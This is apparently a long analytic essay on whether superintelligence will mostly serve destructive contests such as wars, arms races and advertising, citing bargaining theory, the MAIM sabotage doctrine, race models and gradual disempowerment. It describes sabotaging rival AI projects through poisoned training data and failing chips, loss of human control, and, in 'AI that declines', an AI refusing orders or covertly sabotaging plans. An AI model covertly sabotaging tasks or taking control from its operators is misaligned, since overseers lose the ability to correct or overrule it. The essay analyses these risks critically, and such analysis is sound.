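Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that biology lacks the high-quality data such an AI would need. Amodei partly anticipated this objection, since he expects AI to design and direct new experiments as well as analyze old data, which could produce some of the missing data. Those experiments would still take laboratories and time, so the objection is a better reason to doubt his dates than the benefits.

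Amodei is less sure that the benefits would reach everyone. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could spread even to the poorest countries within five to ten years. He calls 20% annual economic growth in poor countries a "dream scenario" that won't happen by default.

On war and politics he comes close to the cancellation premise. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favor peace or democracy, because human conflict is adversarial and AI can help both sides. This is a useful admission from an optimist who sells AI. An army can use AI to counter a rival's new weapon, but no one uses AI to help a tumor resist a new drug. He proposes that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that support it. Even this very hopeful plan would therefore use some of the AI to compete for military superiority, which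 is a positional good.

Amodei's hopes for medicine have hardly changed since then, but he has become more worried about the race between companies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called it "deeply unclear" whether our institutions are mature enough for such power. He complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in the time it takes Congress to act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he still believed that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, but he wanted companies to slow down, partly because commercial incentives could start a race to the bottom and make the risks more acute.

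Anthropic had tried to start what he calls a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. If that had worked well enough, he would have had less reason to ask for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he argued that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. A general slowdown could benefit whichever company is ahead, which is a reason to let someone else set the pace. Amodei could still be right that a slower pace is needed.

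### Share of use and share of harm

Even if nearly every use of AI is beneficial, the few harmful ones could leave people worse off overall. Suppose that 99 out of 100 uses each do $10 worth of good, while the other is part of a contest and does $1,000 worth of harm to outsiders. The good adds up to $990, so the net result is a $10 loss. A usage study would still correctly report that 99% of uses were beneficial. If only one use in 1,000 were harmful, it would have to do more than $9,990 worth of harm to outweigh the rest.

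Some uses of AI matter far more than others. If the false report about the Chinese ship had started a war, the harm from that one use of a chatbot would have outweighed the good from an enormous number of recipes and homework answers. Likewise, a single cure for Alzheimer's disease might be worth more than everything advertisers waste on AI in a decade.

The claim that superintelligence will "mostly" bring waste or harm could therefore be about how often people will use AI against each other, or about its total effect. The first reading fits poorly with what people do with chatbots today. The second could still be true, but only if some contests do very great harm. War obviously does, but many of the contests that researchers have measured don't. Races between high-speed traders, for example, cost other investors only a tiny fraction of each trade.

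## Would superintelligence end these contests?

The harm a contest does also depends on how long it lasts. According to the persistence premise, superintelligence won't end the contests people use it for. That could be wrong if one side won for good, if the rivals made a deal or agreed on limits, if there were so much of everything that fighting over it seemed pointless, or if the AI itself declined to take part.

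### Winning for good

If superintelligence gave one country a decisive advantage, that country could impose its will on all its rivals. This would end the arms race, because no rival could still compete.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), defined a singleton as a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and controls such things as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine. It might do little more than keep the peace, and most people might hardly notice it.

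Any singleton could stop arms races, but whether everyone else benefits depends on who controls it. When a country is badly run, some of its people can leave, and better-run countries may overtake it or give reformers something to copy. None of that would help under a bad singleton. As Bostrom put it, "All the eggs are in one basket." With good enough surveillance, a bad singleton might last forever. A final victory would therefore disprove the persistence premise but not the direction premise, because AI would still serve those who controlled it, and they would no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

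The prospect of such a victory could also make rivals compete much harder for it. In the simple contest model, two equal rivals each spend a quarter of the prize's value. If winning once meant never having to compete again, and this raised the prize's value from 100 to 1,000, each would spend 250 instead of 25.

It isn't clear that superintelligence would give anyone so large a lead. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and still couldn't dictate to the Soviet Union. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take the possibility of such a lead seriously because superintelligence could speed up all military research at once. It might find a way to locate every nuclear submarine or shoot down every incoming missile, and the other side's nuclear weapons would then no longer deter an attack. But they acknowledge that a country would still need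 factories to build a missile shield, however good the design.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI training data supplier Scale AI, argue that rivals wouldn't wait for someone to win. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

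A state that feared a rival's AI project would begin by spying on it. It might then get an insider to corrupt the training data, or have hackers quietly make the chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the data center's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the building. The rival could put its data center deep underground, but construction would take three to five times as long, and hackers and insiders could still sabotage it. If every state expected its rivals to respond this way, none would have much reason to try for a decisive advantage.

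If MAIM works, nobody wins, so the contest continues. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise states to secure their supply of drones, build AI into military command and make their own AI chips. They don't want the standoff to last for decades, and they hope it would push states to accept inspections. In the meantime, though, both rivals would continue to arm under their plan.

The threat depends on each side knowing what the other is building. A data center that runs a shopping assistant may look much like one that trains a superintelligence, and a software breakthrough might not require a new building that satellites could photograph. A state that guesses wrong could start a war by attacking an ordinary commercial data center. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that rivals agree in advance on what each kind of attack would mean, and that they put large data centers far from cities. The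 advice is sensible, but it assumes a real chance that someone will bomb a data center.

### Why rivals fight when they could make a deal

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so it is puzzling that sensible governments ever fight. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) explained what has to go wrong for them to do so.

Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each side more than 40 and less than 60. If one side has a p% chance of winning and war costs each side c, both do better with any split that gives that side more than p − c and less than p + c.

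Secrets can prevent a deal. If each government privately believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from a war after losses, and 100 can't be split so that both get 60. They can't resolve this by sharing what they know, because a country that describes its secret weapon helps the enemy prepare for it, and a country without one would like to pretend it has one.

A deal can also fail because nobody can enforce it. Suppose both sides know that next year one side's chance of winning will jump from 50% to 90%. The weaker side would then gain nothing from a war, since it could expect to win only 10 and fighting would cost it 10, so it would have to accept almost any terms. Fighting today is worth 40 to it, so it attacks. The rising side also gets only 40 from this war, and both would have preferred an even split that lasted. The rising side can promise that, and may even mean it,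 but nothing will stop it from asking for more next year.

To prevent the war, the rising side would have to hand over at least 40 before the jump, in a form it couldn't take back later. Money might work, but land probably wouldn't. Fearon stresses that the weaker side may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. A slower change is less dangerous, because war is worth fighting only if the expected loss of power is large enough.

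A first-strike advantage causes a similar problem. If whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time, attacking first is worth 65 − 10 = 55 for either side, and no split gives both sides 55. Fearon doubted that this alone often causes wars, since even in July 1914 leaders didn't reason so simply. He thought it more often narrows the range of possible deals, which makes the other problems harder to solve.

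Fearon also considered prizes that can't be divided, such as a throne, but noted that rivals can usually pay each other or trade something else. Powell (2006) later argued that rivals fight in these cases, too, because they can't commit to keeping their promises. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) adds that Fearon's conditions make war possible but not certain, so particular wars remain partly unpredictable.

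Even a deal that holds and prevents war doesn't end the rivalry, because each side's share depends on its chance of winning a war. If one side raises that chance from 50% to 70%, the acceptable range for its share moves from 40–60% to 60–80%. Both sides therefore have reason to keep arming in peacetime, if only to get better terms.

### Would AI make deals easier?

Gawdat hopes that rival AIs would settle a war in a microsecond. But in Fearon's argument the obstacle isn't that diplomats are slow.

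AI could help resolve honest disagreements about who would win a war. War is complicated enough that two good analysts can look at the same armies and reach different conclusions. If both governments had AIs that forecast wars very well, and gave them the same facts, their estimates should be close. But a government can still keep the best facts to itself, and AI could create more secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "fog of war machine" that would produce elaborate deceptions to hide a country's plans or strength.

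AI might also make promises easier to believe. Two countries could jointly build a system that neither could change alone, and have it run a shared border or release payments on a schedule. But either could still send soldiers to unplug it, so the system would have to control something that neither country could easily seize. Perhaps a superintelligence could design such an arrangement, but nobody has shown how.

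The effect on shifts in power looks worse. Armies usually take years to grow, which gives the other side time to respond or negotiate. If a country could double its military strength in a few months by training a better AI, Fearon's jump from 50% to 90% would become much more realistic. Fear of such shifts has led people to consider preventive attacks before. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. Sabotage under MAIM would be a preventive attack on a smaller scale.

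Machines could also reduce the losses of governments that start wars. If each side lost only robots and its losses fell from 10 to 2, the range of acceptable splits would shrink from 40–60 to 48–52, and a smaller mistake would be enough to cause a war.

Bargaining is therefore most likely to fail while AI is improving quickly and unevenly. It would have a better chance later, if the rivals' capabilities leveled off at similar levels. Fearon suggests that the rising side could get through the dangerous period by giving away some of the source of its strength. In the past that often meant territory. With AI it could mean chips or access to the best model, though few governments would find that easy to justify to voters.

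### Equal cuts

Rivals can also leave the dispute unsettled and agree to spend less on it. In the simple contest model, each side spends 25 for an even chance of winning 100, so it nets 25 on average. If both agree to spend only 5, each still has an even chance but nets 45 on average.

But either side can gain by cheating. If its rival keeps to 5, a cheater does best by spending about 17. It then wins 78% of the time and nets 60 on average, while the honest side nets 17. Both know this in advance, so neither will cut its spending unless it can check that the other has too.

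The two sides also have to agree on what counts as an equal cut. If one country has 100 missiles and the other has 50, and each scraps 40, they are left with 60 and 10, so the stronger side goes from having twice as many to six times as many. If each scraps 40% instead, they keep 60 and 30, and the ratio doesn't change.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. It saved all three countries a lot of money for a while. But their navies started competing in cruisers, which the treaty limited much less strictly. Japan resented its lower number and left the treaty in the 1930s.

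To check a limit on AI, inspectors would need something they could count. They would have to notice cheating before the cheater gained a useful lead, without learning secrets unrelated to the agreement. Other states would also need a response that made cheating unattractive. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to AI development because it lacks all of this, and because armies want some of the capabilities that would trigger the halt.

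Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI as the inspector, though they call the idea speculative. The AI would examine the code and commands inside a data center and report only whether the facility was creating a forbidden kind of model. A human inspector might remember other things and pass them on, but the countries could erase the AI afterwards. They would still have to trust whoever built it.

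Inspectors could probably count advanced chips, since only a few factories make them and large data centers use a lot of power. Checking what the chips are used for would be much harder, because a data center could switch from helping hospitals to choosing bombing targets on the same day. So an agreement to limit the building of more powerful AI is more realistic than one to keep AI out of war or advertising.

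### When both rivals fear a disaster

Two recent papers examine whether rivals might hold back out of self-interest, without anyone forcing them. Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) after Amodei asked AI companies to slow down and the heads of several other companies voiced support.

In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Racing therefore brings more profit now but makes that disaster more likely.

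Whether firms race or hold back depends on the size of the risk. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as strongly as its rival's progress lowers them, and safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development. The unit of time is how long a racing firm needs to multiply its profits by about seven while its rival stands still. If the risk of disaster while AI development is ahead of safety research is constant and below about 39% per unit of time, any lasting agreement to go slowly breaks down. Above about 63%, holding back is stable, and it is no longer stable for both firms to race regardless of the danger. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects from the other. These two firms could therefore face a one-in-three chance of ruin in that time and still race. The numbers are only illustrative, and Fudenberg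 and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to the public would race less.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in the middle range of risk. If a firm can develop a model for months before anyone else finds out, it can build a lead that its rival can't erase by speeding up later. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would help by reducing the time before rivals find out. When the risk is low enough, though, the firms race no matter how open they are.

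Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two such states directly. Each either races toward superintelligence or pauses. If a state that raced gets there first, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both states suffer. If a state that paused gets there first, it wins more slowly but safely. The model measures the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win, so a harm of 5 is five times as large as that benefit.

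The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable states with a cost of 5, where the loser gets nothing even if all goes well. It shows one state's average result.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You pause** | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| **You race** | 0.08 | −0.33 |

A state should pause if its rival does. If the rival races, the state should race too, because pausing alone would give up most of its chance of winning while leaving it exposed to most of the danger. Both states would much rather pause together, so they need a good reason to trust each other.

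With these settings, a joint pause becomes stable once losing control is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but pausing alone makes sense only when that ratio is above about 8.9. If coming second were less bad, with a value of 0.3, those thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. An unequal race can be harder to stop, because a state that is far behind may gamble on racing even while the leader pauses.

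Roussel and colleagues conclude that a pause may be closer than people think because fear of losing control is growing. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. But Hegseth's order to put speed ahead of caution is evidence against this. Two of the researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause. The model also treats the race as a single decision, whereas real states could pause for a year and then resume.

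Both papers give some reason to hope that the race to build AI can be limited. But their arguments, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument against racing, depend on the risk of a disaster that would also hurt the winner, so they offer much less hope for everyday contests such as advertising. Making AI safer could even weaken restraint, because a general who trusts his AI has one less reason not to use it.

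### The Paris Call and the UN's appeal

On November 9, 2026, the leaders of nine countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, signed a declaration on AI safety with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits them to work on common tests for advanced models, publish non-sensitive results in a comparable form, and warn each other of serious incidents. Developers promised to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

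The Paris Call falls short of an agreement on limits because its signatories didn't cap how powerful a model may be or set consequences for breaking its promises. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The declaration covers dangerous misuse and loss of control, but it doesn't address what armies, trading firms or advertisers may do with AI that works as intended.

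It could still be a useful first step. Rivals would learn more about each other's progress from comparable test results and early warnings, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is hard to sustain without this kind of information. But the firms and governments that most need to watch each other would all have to take part.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The appeal at least addresses every country, including the United States and China, the two that matter most. But Guterres can't make any country agree, and those two each have a veto in the Security Council.

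### Rivalry amid plenty

Superintelligence might make some prizes not worth fighting for. If it made solar power extremely cheap, an oil field worth $10 billion might be worth only $1 billion, and fewer governments would risk a war over it. But cheap energy wouldn't create more coastline or more seats in parliament, or give anyone more than 24 hours of attention a day.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which machines can do every job better than people. People might keep striving there partly because they want more than others have. Making everyone richer can't satisfy that wish, because rank is a positional good.

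Contests over status may at least become less harmful, because people can choose what to compete at. A town with 50 clubs can have 50 champions, and those who lose can still enjoy the activity. Power is harder to share out in this way, since a country with the second-strongest army may be conquered by the country with the strongest. Abundance could therefore end many fights over resources but leave the most dangerous contests, those over power, in place.

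Plenty might not last, either. Economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) models an economy in which machines can do more and more human jobs. At first, machines make workers more productive and wages rise. Once machines can replace most workers, wages may fall as fast as the price of computers. The economy meanwhile grows very quickly. When Hanson announced an earlier version of the paper in 1998, he wrote that growth could easily become ten times as fast or more.

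Individuals can get poorer in this booming economy because machine minds are cheap to copy. If the economy grew 100-fold while the number of minds grew 10,000-fold, minds would have, on average, a hundredth as much as before. Whether that would be bad depends partly on whether machines can be badly off, which nobody knows. Humans might do well if they owned the machines. In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan says he and Hanson agreed that the few remaining humans might live far above subsistence while vast numbers of machines earned only enough to keep running.

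Wages might not fall even in a fully automated economy. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* points out that people could still earn high wages if abundant machines made human work more valuable, though wages would be a small share of income. A country could keep its machines well off by limiting the number of copies. But a rival that allowed more copies might outgrow it, so the two would need another agreement on limits and a way to verify compliance.

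Moving into space wouldn't necessarily end these contests, because having more resources doesn't stop a race if each side still wants to reach them first. Bostrom cites an earlier model of Hanson's in which rival colonists race to claim new territory and burn up much of what they find along the way. Only some authority over all of them could prevent this.

### AI that declines

A superintelligence with good values might refuse to help with a destructive contest at all, as Gawdat hopes.

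A contest wouldn't end just because one side's AI refused to take part. An army could switch to another supplier's AI, as the Pentagon did after Anthropic refused its terms. If only the defender's AI refused to fight, the invader would win sooner. Refusal could stop a war only if nearly every sufficiently capable AI refused, including those an army had trained for itself.

Superintelligence could conceivably end these contests. Bostrom suggested that all sufficiently advanced minds might come to share the same basic values, or that a moral code might spread because those who followed it treated each other better. An AI that helped with an invasion would then have far fewer willing partners than one that kept to the code. A group of AIs united in this way would be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense. But no one knows whether advanced minds would agree on values, and armies have a strong reason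 to train their AIs not to.

Even if using superintelligence to end wars worked, the AI would have to decide which wars were just, and people disagree about that. An AI that refused to take part in any war would have left Ukraine to face a larger army without its help, while one that chose sides would have more influence over world politics than most governments. An elected government that failed to change the AI's decision would have no court to appeal to. If many countries relied on copies of one model, a single mistake in its values would affect all of them.

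Hendrycks and colleagues propose a narrower rule. They reject what they call "sanctimonious" AI, which refuses whenever something might cause harm or offense. Their AI would be loyal to its user but would take as much care as a reasonable person to avoid harming others, and it wouldn't break the law or lie. The rule would forbid the invented claims that persuasive models make, but it would allow an honest advertising war between two insurers and probably most lawful military work.

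It also matters whether an AI only refuses an order or takes action of its own. Soldiers are expected to refuse a clearly illegal order, but not to take over the army. If an AI declined to plan a massacre and told its operators why, people could still overrule it by doing the work themselves or using another system, but they would not have that choice if it secretly sabotaged the plan or made its own peace with the enemy.

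A narrow rule wouldn't prevent most of the waste, because most wasteful contests are legal and each side usually has a decent reason for taking part. An AI that refused to help with any contest would turn away a tenant fighting an unfair eviction. One that helped only the deserving side would have to identify that side, usually with only the account of the person asking for help.

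## From wasted effort to catastrophe

The argument could support three conclusions that differ greatly in seriousness. The mildest is that people will miss out on benefits AI could have brought. A stronger one is that contests will do serious harm, leaving many people worse off than if nobody had built the AI. The strongest is that humanity will suffer a catastrophe, meaning that people die out or permanently lose control of their future.

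Evidence that contests waste effort or cause local harm doesn't show that they will end in catastrophe. In Turner's illustrative calculation, the growth of zero-sum work leaves people 44% richer after 25 years instead of 64% richer. That is a large loss, but people still end up better off than they started. The missiles that hit the school in Minab did terrible harm, but they didn't endanger people in Brazil. A contest becomes a catastrophe only if the harm spreads almost everywhere and whatever usually stops the contest fails. Most contests stop because the rivals run out of money, soldiers or patience.

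Smaller harms can add up, though. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual catastrophe, in which lesser disruptions weaken a society until one critical event brings it down. A country with a failing power grid and a government nobody trusts might not recover from a cyberattack it would have survived ten years earlier. Evidence of smaller harms would then be some evidence of catastrophic risk, but only if the damage built up faster than people repaired it.

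### No known case

AI Impacts objects to the strongest conclusion. Grace and her co-authors know of no destructive competition that has threatened the whole species. Even the Second World War killed only about 3% of the world's people, and the population still grew over the 1940s.

Their other objection is that AI could make such contests milder, and that this effect might be larger. Rivals race partly because they don't know who will win. If a country could reliably learn from AI that it was too far behind to catch up, it might stop trying, much as the weaker side spends less in the simple contest model. It might also attack while it still could. AI Impacts also notes that using AI to respond to attacks could make a nuclear standoff safer or more dangerous.

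Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent. By the mid-1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union had built more than 60,000 warheads between them, mostly because each saw how many the other had. In 1983, a Soviet officer named Stanislav Petrov was monitoring satellite data in a bunker near Moscow when the computers reported incoming American missiles. He decided it was a false alarm. Sunlight on the tops of clouds had triggered it, as the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018) recounts.

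Rivals with nuclear weapons have since gone 77 years without a nuclear war, but this is less reassuring than it looks. If the risk had been 5% a year, they would have had only a 2% chance of getting this far, so the risk was probably lower. But at 1% a year they would have had a 46% chance, so the record can't rule out a risk that high. The record also couldn't include a contest that killed everybody, because no one would be left to record it.

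Still, a near miss isn't a catastrophe. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, and leave about three billion alive. The nuclear arms race shows that rivalry can lead sensible governments to build weapons that could kill most of humanity, but not that they will use them. Fear of those weapons may also have prevented other wars.

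CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* calls the comparison between AI and a nuclear attack misleadingly simple and warns that it could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

### Too fast to stop

The most direct way for AI to cause a catastrophe is to help start a nuclear war that nobody chose. Suppose an army lets software respond to attacks because its officers are too slow, and its rival does the same. One system mistakes a glitch for an attack and fires, and the two sides exchange strikes faster than anyone can work out what happened. The losing side then turns to nuclear weapons.

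In 2023 Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues called this a "flash war", by analogy with the Flash Crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes. Prices recovered much of the loss the same day, after a Chicago exchange paused trading in an important contract for five seconds, but nobody has the authority to pause two armies in the same way.

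The war would probably have to turn nuclear to threaten humanity. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke compared swarms of autonomous drones with AI used in or around nuclear forces, and considered the latter far more dangerous.

The last step, from a fast conventional fight to a nuclear launch, is the least certain. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to let AI decide whether to launch. In a King's College London study, language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of crisis simulations, but leaders have good reasons not to put them in charge. An enemy could feed an AI false information, there are no data from past nuclear wars to train it on, and politicians rarely give away their most important decisions. American law also calls for keeping a human in the loop, and in 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never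 have the authority to launch.

The commentary nevertheless predicts that AI will make nuclear war more likely by affecting the people who decide whether to launch. They have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response. New missiles that use AI to maneuver around sensors could cut that to less than ten. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) adds that current AI could overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their mental blind spots. A president with six minutes to review a large amount of AI-generated analysis would still make the decision, but may do little more than approve what the AI recommends.

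Governments could also have a motive to delegate decisions to AI. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, consider how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a president would order a strike if American cities would be destroyed in return, but it can't assume that a machine would hold back. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, that as far as he and his colleagues could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command and communications.

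Speed matters less to a country that can safely wait. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that AI's effect depends mainly on how confident countries are that they could retaliate after a first strike. A country with submarines hidden at sea can wait to see whether an alarm is real, but a country that expects to lose all its missiles in the first hour can't. Horowitz thinks the pessimists rely on strong assumptions that the uncertainties will turn out badly.

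Fearon, who wrote the theory of why rivals fight, doubts that a first strike could reliably destroy a rival's ability to retaliate, even with AGI. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that the attacker could never test the whole plan in the real world, and that the defender could use decoys, move its missiles at random and keep its systems offline.

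But leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that a country might attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was impossible. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford University, writes in The Insider that new technologies rarely bring a lasting advantage, but that states may attack because they think they have one or feel too vulnerable to wait.

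### Burdette and colleagues on the causes of war

In 2025 Zachary Burdette and colleagues concluded in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that fears of AI causing wars are overstated. The World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?* quotes their statement that "decisions to start wars are fundamentally about politics, not technology". Better drones give a government a new way to fight but don't give it a reason to. The United States and Iran, for example, had been enemies for decades before the US military used Maven to pick targets in Iran.

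In the World Peace Foundation's essay, Alex de Waal replies that the claim may be true but that any risk above zero is cause for alarm. That standard is too strict to be much use, because no technology is free of risk. But small risks add up. If AI raised the chance of nuclear war by 0.1 percentage points a year, the added risk would come to nearly 10% over a century.

Burdette and colleagues also separate politics from technology too neatly. In Fearon's theory, an expected shift in power can be a reason to attack, and technology can cause such a shift. Burdette and colleagues' conclusion is also about a new wave of international conflict, but a single nuclear war would be enough for a catastrophe. AI could make such a war more likely without changing the total number of wars.

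### Handing over the decisions

People could also lose control without a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine armies giving AI one decision after another because it decides faster and better than officers do. Every army would prefer to automate less, but none trusts the others to hold back. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) warns that military automation shifts authority to machines in ways people may not have deliberately chosen.

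*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less obvious reason, which the paper suggests may matter more, is that companies and states need people's work. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

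If AI did people's work better and more cheaply, companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to those that didn't. Workers would lose their wages and their influence as customers. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to listen to voters, and those companies could use their wealth to fight any law that limited them. People's economic losses would therefore weaken them politically too. All this could happen even if AI were perfectly obedient, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each system with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough.

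Kulveit and colleagues distinguish losing influence from losing the means to live. Suppose the economy grows 100-fold. If people's share of it falls from 100% to 5%, they are five times as rich, although they direct almost none of it. If their share falls to 0.5%, they have half as much as before, and AI companies may outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues consider even the first outcome an enormous loss, because people could no longer choose what the economy was for. Many people might accept that outcome, but they would be relying on someone else to keep providing for them.

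Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that people would fight back. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse, so in their account society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have often changed how a technology developed by opposing it or finding other uses for it. He expects major upheaval as people anticipate very advanced AI, perhaps before it arrives, and calls this a "social singularity". The upheaval could itself be destructive, but it makes an unnoticed decline less likely.

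Kulveit and colleagues considered resistance, and answered that a society's economic, cultural and political problems would reinforce each other. The weakest part of their argument is the timing, because it requires people to lose their power before they use it to resist. Early on, workers can still strike and voters can still change the government. A law that required human managers would bind every company in the country, so none would lose business at home by obeying it. But it wouldn't bind foreign companies or armies, which makes rivalry between countries the hardest part of the problem.

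The loss of control would also have to be irreversible. A bank that lets AI approve its loans can give that job back to people next year, provided it still employs someone who can assess borrowers.

### When nobody believes a warning

Competition to persuade could make people worse at recognizing danger. Suppose companies and political campaigns train AI to win people over, as in "Moloch's Bargain", and some gain an advantage by making false claims. Their rivals then do the same. People come across so many convincing fakes that they stop believing true reports as well, and they ignore warnings of a real emergency.

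Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful ideas used to have a natural limit, because a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could spread beliefs among themselves and to people, such a belief might outlast those communities. AI could also try out new versions of it faster than people learned to resist the old ones.

An early example comes from the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Someone used AI to fake a recording of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, and the clip circulated along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, the fakes spread faster than any intelligence service could verify them. But the two countries announced a ceasefire the same day.

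It would take much more than public confusion to leave a government unable to respond. Governments have their own radar, spies and telephone lines, and they can often act in an emergency before the whole public agrees. The experiments on social media feeds also give little support to the idea that competition for attention is tearing societies apart. However, AI Frontiers notes that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers.

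Confusion can't kill everyone by itself, but it can make other dangers harder to stop. Suppose ten serious threats arise in a century and governments respond in time to 90% of them, so one gets through. If distrust reduced that rate to 60%, four would get through.

### A ruler who needs nobody

The winner of a contest could also rule without any check. Rulers have always needed other people to work, pay taxes and fight, but a ruler with superintelligence might not. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need is a large part of why states educated their citizens and gave them rights. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, became democracies after their authoritarian governments had needed educated citizens for two generations.

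Soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. An obedient AI army would have stormed it. A ruler with such an army, and with machines to run the economy, could ignore strikes, protests and unpaid taxes.

De Waal thinks the people who control AI are more frightening than AI itself, and complains that only their own self-restraint limits them. Courts and elections still restrain them to some extent, as Anthropic's partial victory over the Pentagon shows, but judges depend on officials and police who are willing to carry out their rulings.

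The weakest part of this story is how one ruler would come to control the whole world. A decisive advantage might allow it, but Fearon argues that even a country with an enormous economic and military lead from AI couldn't safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons, which nine countries now have. Nuclear weapons could cause a catastrophe, but they also make permanent world rule less likely.

They don't protect people from their own governments, though. Several countries could each end up with a ruler who needed nobody. That would be terrible for the people living there, but it wouldn't be a catastrophe for humanity while freer countries survived.

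### What superintelligence would add

Today's AI has sped up targeting and made persuasive writing easy to produce, but people still do a great deal of work that it can't. Superintelligence could remove the need for people to do that work, which would make both people's gradual loss of influence and a ruler who doesn't need anyone's cooperation much more plausible. It matters less to the risk of accidental war, since a much simpler computer system was enough to create that danger in 1983.

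Superintelligence might also give far more people the means to cause a catastrophe. Fearon worries less about war between great powers than about AI helping individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. If nine governments could each destroy civilization, and each had a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, the total risk would be about 0.9% a year. With 1,000 groups at the same odds, it would be about 63%. Such attacks would be closer to crime than to open rivalry, but rivalry could stop governments from agreeing to keep the most dangerous AI away from these groups.

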